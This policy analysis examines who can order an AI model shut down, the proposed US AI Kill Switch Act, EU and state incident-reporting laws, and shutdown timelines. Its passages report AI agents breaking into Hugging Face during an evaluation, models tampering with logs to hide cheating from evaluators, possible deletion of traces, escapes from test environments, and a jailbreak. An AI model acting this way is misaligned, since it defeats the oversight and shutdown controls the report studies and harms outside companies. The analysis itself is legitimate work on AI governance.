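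Defenders of open weights also point out that an off switch can be used badly. The US order of June 2026 left customers without Fable 5 for 18 days over a jailbreak whose seriousness experts disputed. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 for its paying subscribers and promised to publish the weights the following week. Kira Nolan observed in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon* that the order did not apply to that model. A firm with its own copy could keep using it whatever the US government or Z.ai later decided.

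Hugging Face soon benefited from this independence when its staff used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to study July's attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). A safety filter had kept them from using commercial models. As with a withdrawal, an outside company controlled whether they could use the model. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* that by early August commentators were citing the episode in a debate over whether the US should ban open-weight AI. Such a ban would not stop Chinese developers from publishing models, which already account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*).

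Publishing a model's weights protects users from its withdrawal if they have the hardware to run it. If the model needs a large server, users without one still depend on a host, though they may be able to choose among several. Publication also protects people who want to run the model without safeguards, and the publisher can't limit the protection to other users.

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, but a developer can delay it by first offering the model through its own service. Z.ai planned a gap of about a week for GLM-5.2. That would have been long enough to catch GPT-4o's flattery, but too short to catch Anthropic's 2025 routing fault. A longer trial would reveal more problems, though it can't show what outsiders will do once they can change the weights.

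## Who can order a model to be turned off?

A developer's published safety rules usually cover who may approve a launch, but they contain much less about who may order a withdrawal. Governments can use various laws to force a company to act, though most of these were written for other purposes. In July 2026, two members of the US Congress proposed a government power designed specifically for AI systems.

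### Who decides inside the company

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each publish a safety framework, which lists dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all five promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they set themselves. California has required the largest developers to publish a framework since January 2026, but the law does not let the state order a shutdown.

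| Framework | Who decides | Provision for a model already in service |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group; the board can overrule them | Urgent review, but no set rule for withdrawal |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Withdrawal if the company cannot provide even interim safeguards |
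| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Internal safety and compliance councils | Revised safeguards; deployment may go on hold |
| Meta, February 2025 | Senior managers | None; the rules cover stopping development and holding back a release |
| xAI, August 2025 | No named officer | Temporary full shutdown if running the system would materially raise the chance of a catastrophe |

Anthropic's 2025 policy had the clearest rule. If a deployed model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, and Anthropic could not provide a stopgap, the company would replace it with a less capable model. The third version of the policy, adopted in February 2026, relies less on such fixed rules and more on regular risk reports and the judgement of Anthropic's leaders. Meta's silence on withdrawing models is easier to understand, because when it wrote its framework it was publishing the weights of its main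 models and could not have withdrawn them.

The triggers in all five documents concern catastrophes, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Neither GPT-4o's flattery nor Grok's antisemitic posts came near such a threshold, and OpenAI and xAI handled both as product failures. For such failures, the engineers and managers on duty usually have the authority to roll back a change.

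Staff on duty may also be the first to see a much worse problem, as OpenAI's on-call staff were in June 2026. Two months later, the company was still writing detailed rules on who may stop a run. A framework that reserves the decision for the chief executive is of little use at five on a Sunday morning unless someone more junior may act first. Companies have good reason to allow this, because stopping by mistake interrupts service for some hours, which may do far less harm than continuing by mistake.

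Four of the five companies have also signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories commit to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if they find its risks unacceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, and each company makes the first judgement about whether its model's risks are unacceptable.

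### What European authorities can order

The EU's AI Act treats a finished system differently from the model inside it. For "high-risk" systems, which include software for choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, Article 14 requires that the person in charge be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. An organisation using the system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

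These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Even then, the stop button will halt only the system, not the model it uses. If a bank halts its credit software, the model behind it will continue to run for the provider's other customers.

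The European Commission holds this power over the models themselves. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties on providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which suits a company that neglects its duties better than an agent running out of control on a network. The power covers only the EU market, so a provider could comply and still serve the model everywhere else.

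National regulators have moved faster by using privacy law. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the data it used in training and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found that more people used tools that bypass national blocks.

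The Chinese company DeepSeek did not cooperate with the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, saying that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025, the Garante issued an order against DeepSeek over its handling of personal data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores. The order had no effect on anyone running DeepSeek's R1 model independently, because the company had published the model's weights ten days earlier.

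### American powers before the bill

In June, the US Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at a time when the US had no law about shutting down AI models. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein criticised the order in the online journal Lawfare. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he argued that the order showed how much control officials could exert over the most advanced AI on national security grounds, even though no consistent set of legal rules told them when to use that control or what standard to apply.

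The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete algorithms that they built with improperly obtained data, in several settlements since 2019. Deletion is more drastic than a shutdown, but these cases take months or years and concern past violations of consumer law, so they would not help in an emergency.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system fast enough. If private firms would not act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown would be through the courts.

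### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explicit power to order a model to be turned off. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through an API or a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. The company does not have to have developed the system, so Amazon could be covered for the Claude models it runs on Bedrock. The department could then send an order directly to Amazon, which controls those servers. A company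 that offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. The department would have to update the definitions every year, taking into account the burden on small businesses and how a developer makes its weights available.

Under the bill, covered companies would need the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) adds throttling, or slowing a system down, to this list. In the bill's text, throttling is only one of several graduated measures that the department must consider when it writes the detailed rules, along with disabling a single capability and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls this a "deployment-corrections framework", the term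 O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023 for very similar measures.

The department could issue an order once it had consulted the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
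- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check by audit or inspection.

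After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, a company could be fined up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so violating the emergency provisions for 25 days could cost it a year's revenue. A violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency might therefore owe nothing if it repaired the switch within that time.

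### The incidents the bill might miss

Lieu's office says that the bill addresses the problems behind two incidents, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the June order against Anthropic, but the text probably covers neither. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill excludes structured testing and applies to systems offered to others. The department's lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that agents that have entered another company's servers are no longer in one. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still under way.

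The timing may explain the poor fit. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI acknowledged its part in it.

| Case | Could the department order a stop? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face during an evaluation | Doubtful, because of the exclusion for testing |
| Researchers find a jailbreak in a model on sale, as with Fable 5 | Probably not, unless someone uses it to cause harm on the listed scale |
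| A customer's agent hides its actions from a monitor | Yes, even if it has done no damage |
| A customer's agent deletes email it should have kept | Arguably, because the definition of loss of control has no minimum level of harm |
| Criminals run a downloaded open-weight model | Only against a company the bill covers, which could not stop the downloaded copies |

The bill therefore seems too narrow for the cases that prompted it and possibly too broad for minor ones. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, described a power to act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only in the passage on graduated measures that companies might have to build. The emergency power requires an incident to have already occurred, although successful concealment from a monitor could count as one before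 anyone was harmed.

### Where the bill stands

By late October the bill had twelve cosponsors, ten Democrats and two Republicans, and the House had not voted on it, according to PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*. At the end of November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Otherwise the bill lapses when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and Lieu would have to reintroduce it, though he would then be a leader of the majority party.

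If the bill passed, the department would have 90 days to write the rule requiring shutdown switches. The text sets no such delay for the emergency power, so for some months officials could apparently order shutdowns that companies were not yet required to be able to carry out.

A rival proposal in the Senate would leave the decision with the companies. On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to advance an AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced model in the US to have a kill switch. Kennedy used a procedure that a single senator can stop, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill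 switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Paul's objection to an open-ended mandate is weaker against Lieu's bill, which has cost and revenue thresholds, although a doctor's software may well run on a covered model.

The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch that same month (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

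### Would a government order come sooner?

Supporters of a government shutdown power argue that companies may be too slow or unwilling to turn off their own models. The campaign group ControlAI backs Lieu's bill, and its US executive director, Connor Leahy, said that government must be able to shut AI systems down "when they threaten national security". He called the bill a step towards dealing with a larger danger, human extinction caused by superintelligent AI. ControlAI's earlier essay *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that an engineer who notices a serious problem in another company's model might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. It adds that a regulator with evidence of an imminent emergency might need to stop several companies at once, and has no system for doing so. ControlAI also wants a way for world leaders to warn one another and shut down all systems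 above a certain amount of computing power.

The record of 2026 only partly supports this argument. OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its own agents, but its staff had the alerts, logs and controls, which a government department would not have had. Under Lieu's bill, the department might first learn of an incident from the company's own report, up to 15 days after the company became aware of it. Officials would then have to consult another department and the intelligence director before giving an order that the company's engineers would carry out. This process would slow the response to an accident that the developer wants to stop.

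The power to order a shutdown matters more when the developer knows officials' concerns and does not want to stop, as in the June dispute over Fable 5. Kennedy's bill would have changed nothing in that dispute, because Anthropic already had a working off switch. A company whose revenue depends on a model is poorly placed to judge whether the model is too dangerous to sell, and people who never chose to use the model may suffer if the company is wrong.

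Some arguments in the sponsors' announcement support the switch more than the government's right to use it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, compared the bill to a car's brakes and predicted that developers who can stop their agents will release products faster and win more customers. If he is right, companies have a commercial reason to build the switch with or without an outside authority. The announcement also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. As the announcement describes it, the question was about companies having that ability, which is a more modest proposal than letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order its use.

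### Error, abuse and orders nobody can carry out

Lieu's bill would have made the June order easier to challenge. Officials would have had to determine that a listed incident had occurred, keep their response proportionate and report to Congress. They could also have ordered the model turned off directly, without using export law, which Lieu's office called "awkward".

The protections against a mistaken order are weaker. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and must obey in the meantime, as Anthropic had to. The department then has five days to respond, and if it doesn't, the request fails. The company can go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The bill also does not expressly entitle the company to see the evidence, which was one of Anthropic's complaints in June.

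In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an October Lawfare critique, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Lieu's bill clearly specifies who would use it. The bill is vague about what would be shut off, because an "artificial intelligence system" can be a model, or a tool that uses one and operates autonomously. An order to shut down "such technology" might therefore apply to one agent product or to every service that depends on the same weights. As for when a shutdown would be justified, much would depend on how officials read "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer".

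Such broad wording also leaves room for political abuse. A federal judge has found that the Pentagon retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic. An administration with a similar grievance could look for minor misbehaviour by a company's agents and call it a loss of control. The requirement of a proportionate response and the right to go to court would limit this, but a company might lose many customers before it won its case.

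Foreign customers have their own reasons to worry, since they can't vote in US elections and their governments have no say in a shutdown order. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that other governments were becoming wary of Washington's apparent control over models used around the world. The day before Lieu introduced the bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in American technology, a task that a law with that name would make harder.

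A justified order can still harm people who depend on the model. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warned that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and advised organisations to have a plan. The bill would require the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. During an emergency, users' only protections are the general requirement of proportionality and whatever notice the company can give them. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article by Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, went furthest, arguing that a switch would cause a disaster rather than prevent one. This could happen if an attacker gained control of a switch and used it to stop a model that hospitals or banks depend on. The bill avoids creating a single target for the whole industry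 because it would not require companies to hand the controls to the government.

AI companies have taken different positions on shutdown requirements. In 2023, Microsoft proposed legally required "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure. In 2024, OpenAI and Meta were among the opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Critics of an early draft objected that developers could not shut down models whose weights they had already published, and legislators limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

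Lieu's bill does not contain the limit that California's legislators added. Read literally, it would require a covered company that publishes a model's weights to maintain an ability to shut down "such technology", even though the company cannot have that ability. The department must consider how companies release their weights, so it could solve this in its rules, or it could treat publication as a violation. The copies of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks raise the same difficulty. A company facing a fine of $20 million a day has a strong reason to obey, but it still has no control over a machine that belongs to someone else.

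## What do incident records show, and what do they leave out?

When a government orders a company to turn off a model, officials need a way to check when it went off and whether any copies kept running. Customers and researchers have similar questions about shutdowns that nobody ordered, but they mostly rely on records that companies wrote for other purposes.

### Who writes the records

A status page is a website where a company's staff post notices to tell customers about faults and outages. A notice proves only that the company had acknowledged a problem by a certain time. Anthropic posted its notice about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 00:50 UTC on 13 June 2026, but at least one customer could still use Fable 5 an hour later. Pulsetic's copy labels the suspension "Minor" and shows a peak of one user report an hour, although every customer was losing access to both models. Outside copies are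 still useful because a company can edit its own page.

A postmortem is the account a company writes after investigating an incident. It is usually the best source on causes, since only the company has the internal logs, but the company chooses what to include. OpenAI ended its technical report on the July incident with a list of nearly 70 events, most timed to the minute. Only about five concern what its staff or monitoring tools did, and almost all the rest are actions by the agents. The body of the report describes the alert of 27 June and the advice to let the evaluation continue, but the list omits both.

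Downstream providers' tickets and notices show when a model failed inside one product. They can't show when the developer decided to act, but they can reveal a false claim by the developer. If a developer said it had stopped a model at noon and a customer's log showed answers at one o'clock, the developer would need to explain the discrepancy.

Independent investigators can find things a company left out. Wijk and colleagues noticed that many of OpenAI's agents had stopped at the same moment on 12 July, which OpenAI's timeline does not mention. OpenAI could redact their report before publication, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. CrowdStrike also examined the incident, but OpenAI had hired it to assist the company's outside lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way, partly so they can argue that the findings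 are legally privileged and keep them out of court.

Court records are rarer, but witnesses who lie in them risk prosecution. Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's lack of access to Claude on military networks comes from the company's lawsuits against the Pentagon.

Public databases make incidents easier to find, but they depend on what others have published. The AI Incident Database lists the July attack as incident 1604, with 12 linked reports and a single date, 11 July. The agents were active at Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July, and on 29 July OpenAI shut down the last checkpoint it found, so readers can't calculate a response time from the entry. Some of the 12 reports are the two companies' own posts, so the count overstates the number of independent sources.

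Chatbots can also repeat a company's account. In August, Willison republished instructions that give Claude the dates of the June suspension, because the events happened after its training data ended. Claude is therefore not an independent source for a user who asks it to confirm those dates.

### Four intervals

"How long did the shutdown take?" has no single answer, because the clock can start at several points. It helps to divide the time into four intervals:

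1. from the first sign that a person or monitoring tool noticed until someone able to act recognised a serious problem
2. from recognition until the decision to stop
3. from the decision until the end of normal service
4. from the end of normal service until the last known copy stopped

A long first interval is a reason to improve monitoring, and a long second one is a reason to clarify the rules about who decides. Better tools would shorten the third interval. Shortening the fourth depends on knowing where all the copies are.

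In the table, "normal service" means users' access to the faulty version in the GPT-4o case, customers' access in the June withdrawal, and the ability to run the ExploitGym evaluation in the July halt. "Blank" means the public accounts of the case don't give the times needed.

| Case | Sign to recognition | Recognition to decision | Decision to end of normal service | End of service to last known copy |
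|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | Up to 3 days after release began; testers' earlier warnings have no date | About a day or less | About 24 hours, counted from the start of the rollback | Blank: no end date for paying subscribers |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Blank: no date for Amazon's discovery | About a day from Amazon's warning to the order; the two sides dispute the details | 4 h 38 min from the order, on one account; Anthropic's own decision has no time | Blank: no finishing time for the cloud companies |
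| Halt of OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | About 54 days from the first sighting in late May, or 22 from the alert of 27 June | Blank: no time for the decision on 19 July | Blank: stopping began at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, but the last run's end has no time | About 9 days |

Five of the twelve cells are blank, and several others rely on approximate times. The only interval measured to the minute comes from a script Willison happened to run on his own account.

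OpenAI's figures for 19 July are less precise than they look, because the five and a half hours between the alert and the first recorded stop cover the end of the first interval, all of the second and part of the third. Responders may have spent that time looking for the source, debating whether to stop, or working out how to do it, and each would call for a different remedy. Seven of the eight entries in the event list for that period describe what the agents did. The other, at 17:11, records the deletion of containers and storage volumes that agents had created. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents deleted them, removing traces of their own work, or whether responders did, which would mean they had begun to act 26 minutes before the first recorded stop.

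The first cell in that row is also open to argument. The table dates recognition to 19 July because staff in June did not consider the activity serious enough to interrupt. But responders had traced the June alert to its source, so someone could reasonably say that OpenAI recognised the problem on 27 June and then took 22 days to decide to stop.

The last column covers only reported copies. In June, the copy of Fable 5 that government researchers were testing probably kept running, so the last copy may never have stopped.

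### What the law makes companies report

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident". California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
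- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, through weapons assistance, certain unsupervised crimes or a model evading control.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

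The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The code of practice adds reporting deadlines for companies that have signed it.

| Law | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | In force? |
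|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds above | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services, which may share it with the legislature, the governor, federal officials and state agencies | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same four | 72 hours | An oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same four | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general, who may share it with other officials | From 1 January 2027 |
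| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |

The New York details come from two law firms' summaries, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California and Illinois also require a developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

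The code's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. According to the law firm BCLP, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The longest deadline is 15 days (Jones Day, 2025). Providers of high-risk systems have a separate reporting duty under the AI Act, and most of their other obligations now begin in December 2027.

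None of the three cases in the earlier table clearly meets the states' definition. GPT-4o's flattery and Amazon's jailbreak caused no known injuries of the kind the laws describe. The July attack comes closest, but Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of California's emergency services office told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it became law. After the attack, the company asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

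The best case for a duty to report relies on the fourth kind of incident. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found it uncertain whether any of them was met. The evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests arguably did not apply. It was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In August, OpenAI reported that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from an evaluator. That strengthens the argument about deception, but the state would still have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition to meet.

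Arnold and Llerena object to a rule that makes a developer report only if it already believes a model has deceived someone or become more dangerous, because officials need the report to find that out. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, serious security failures and advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, even when nobody is hurt. This wider duty would take up companies' time, perhaps while they are still trying to stop the model, so Arnold and Llerena propose a short notice at first and a full account once the incident is over.

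Illinois will require a similar short notice, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing the incident. The developer may amend its report later but doesn't have to. California requires the same three items, plus whether the company was using the model internally. A developer could comply with either law without reporting when any alert, decision or stop occurred.

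The EU code requires much more. Signatories must report when the incident began and ended, the chain of events, its causes and what they did in response. They must also report patterns that seem connected to it, which can include near misses. A complete report would probably fill several of the blank cells, at least for the AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that, according to the Commission, a company that reports an incident is not admitting wrongdoing, which may make companies more willing to be frank.

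### Who gets to read the reports

Cal OES promises confidentiality on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where developers and members of the public can report an incident. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Even the California legislators who receive the reports may get versions with trade secrets blacked out, according to the news site CalMatters (2025).

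Some secrecy is reasonable. On 6 July, OpenAI told the software company JFrog about a flaw in Artifactory that OpenAI's agents had exploited. If a public report had described the flaw that day, attackers could have used it against JFrog's other customers before those customers installed a fix. That risk justifies delaying publication by weeks or months, but the exemptions in the two states have no end date.

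Instead, the public will get summaries. California's emergency services office must produce one every year, starting on 1 January 2027, with "anonymized and aggregated" information. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as filed. Illinois has until 1 January 2029 to produce its first. Few companies train models large enough for these laws to apply, so it will be hard to describe an incident in detail without revealing which company was involved, and the first summaries may contain little more than a count.

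Illinois may learn more from audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks, including the part on responding to critical safety incidents. They must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The law does not require the auditor to watch anyone shut down a model.

### What to keep after a shutdown

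A reporting duty is of little use if the evidence is gone before anyone asks for it. Logs often expire automatically, and engineers who rebuild a compromised server may erase them. Information about the lead-up to an incident is "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost", according to act legal.

Statement 41 of the Australian government's AI standard requires its agencies to keep all records related to an AI system they shut down, including those they create during the shutdown, so that they can answer later audits. Agencies must also disable the computing resources dedicated to the system, then wipe or reuse them, and end any cloud services without leaving data behind.

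Suppose an agency retires a chatbot that ran on four rented servers. It might keep the shutdown order, the cloud company's confirmation that each server was terminated, and a record of a failed test request. An auditor could check the four confirmations against the agency's list of servers. If the list had five servers, the auditor would know to ask about the fifth. An agency that only sent requests to a developer's API would have far less evidence of the shutdown, because the model never ran on its servers.

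These requirements are for orderly retirements, and an agency that followed them carelessly in an emergency could destroy evidence. To avoid that, it would have to copy the logs before wiping the servers. Similarly, OpenAI preserved files its agents had left on another company's storage service before removing them from public view. Those files held the credentials that linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

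The American state laws are weaker on keeping incident records. California requires developers who redact a published document to keep the unredacted version for five years. Illinois has the same rule, and also requires large developers to keep each full audit report for as long as a model is deployed and for five years afterward. Neither state requires a company to keep the alerts, commands or server logs from an incident. Signatories of the EU code agree to keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

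### What rarely becomes public

The public knows about the alert of 27 June because the agents later got outside OpenAI's network. If they had stayed inside it, the company would have had no obvious reason to reveal that its staff had seen them misbehave and let them continue. Other companies may have had similar alerts that led to nothing worse. Records of those near misses would show how often staff wrongly let a system continue and how often this does no harm.

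The number of undisclosed incidents could be large. In November, the California governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute have disclosed only a handful between them. The governor's office may have counted individual test runs, known of cases that are not public, or exaggerated.

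Incident records can also leave out failed attempts to stop a model and drills, in which staff practise a shutdown without a real emergency. Neither California nor Illinois requires companies to report a drill, even if the shutdown switch doesn't work. Companies have to report a failed stop during a real incident only if the incident itself must be reported.

These omissions could distort the record in either direction. Suppose a company halts agents 50 times in a year. In 45 cases, the halt takes ten minutes and nobody outside notices. In the other five, it takes hours and customers complain. Outsiders would hear only about those five and conclude that the company is slow to stop its agents. But if the company's switch had also failed in three undisclosed drills, outsiders would overestimate its ability to handle an emergency. Without knowing the total number of attempts, nobody can calculate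 how often a stop fails.

Incident records also make candid companies look worse than those that disclose less. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is voluntary, developers who share information will face more scrutiny than those who don't. OpenAI's July response appears slow partly because OpenAI published the times. Meta has not given comparable times, so nobody can calculate how long its response took.

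California's November recommendations include wider incident reporting and a requirement that companies have verified procedures for shutting down their models. The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law. If it did, someone would have to check before an emergency that a company's shutdown procedure worked, but outsiders would learn the result only if the state published it.

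## What would an emergency shutdown of a more capable system require?

If California or the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act succeed in requiring companies to have a working shutdown procedure, inspectors will need to know what to check. The shutdowns of 2025 and 2026 suggest that a company needs a complete inventory of a model's copies, a way to stop them that the model can't alter, and somebody authorized to use it at any hour. It also needs agreements with every cloud company that hosts a copy, fallback services for the people who depend on the model, and regular shutdown drills. These requirements matter more for a more capable system, because it could do more damage in an hour and might act to keep itself running.

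Some of the best public evidence on how a stop can fail comes from two ordinary outages in which no model misbehaved.

### Engineers who couldn't reach their own servers

On the afternoon of 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or ran badly for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* attributes the outage to a new tool for collecting measurements from Kubernetes, the software that manages its containers. OpenAI runs hundreds of Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of servers with a shared control plane. The tool's settings made every server in a cluster send demanding requests to the control plane at once, and the control plane stopped responding in most of the large clusters.

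Engineers had to remove the tool to end the overload, but they could remove it only through the control plane. They shrank the clusters, blocked network access to the control plane and gave it more capacity, all at the same time, until they could get in and delete the tool. Alerts went out at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, and the engineers knew the cause by 3:16. The first cluster recovered 80 minutes later, at 4:36, and the last at 7:38, 4 hours and 22 minutes after the engineers found the cause.

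Engineers would normally send an emergency stop through the same control plane. If the control plane is overloaded, or an agent has damaged it, the servers may keep running whatever they were already running. Over about 20 minutes in 2024, OpenAI's services began to fail as their saved network addresses expired, because they relied on the control plane to find one another's addresses.

OpenAI promised to build a "break-glass" route to let engineers reach the control plane in any circumstances. It also planned to make its servers less dependent on the control plane, so that a similar fault would not take ChatGPT down. Without the break-glass route, the second change would make an emergency stop harder, because a model could run for longer while nobody could control its servers.

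### An off switch that took 40 minutes

On 29 May 2025, Google added new checks to Service Control, the program that decides whether to allow each request to Google Cloud, along with a "red-button" to turn the checks off. On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the system and made Service Control crash repeatedly around the world. The times below come from Google's incident report, as reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Ventrata, whose online checkouts depended on Google Cloud.

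| Time since the policy change | Event |
|---|---|
| Seconds | The faulty data reaches every region |
| 2 minutes | Engineers start work |
| 10 minutes | They know the cause and are preparing the switch |
| 25 minutes | The switch is ready to send out |
| 40 minutes | The switch has reached every region |
| About 1 hour | Google posts its first public notice |
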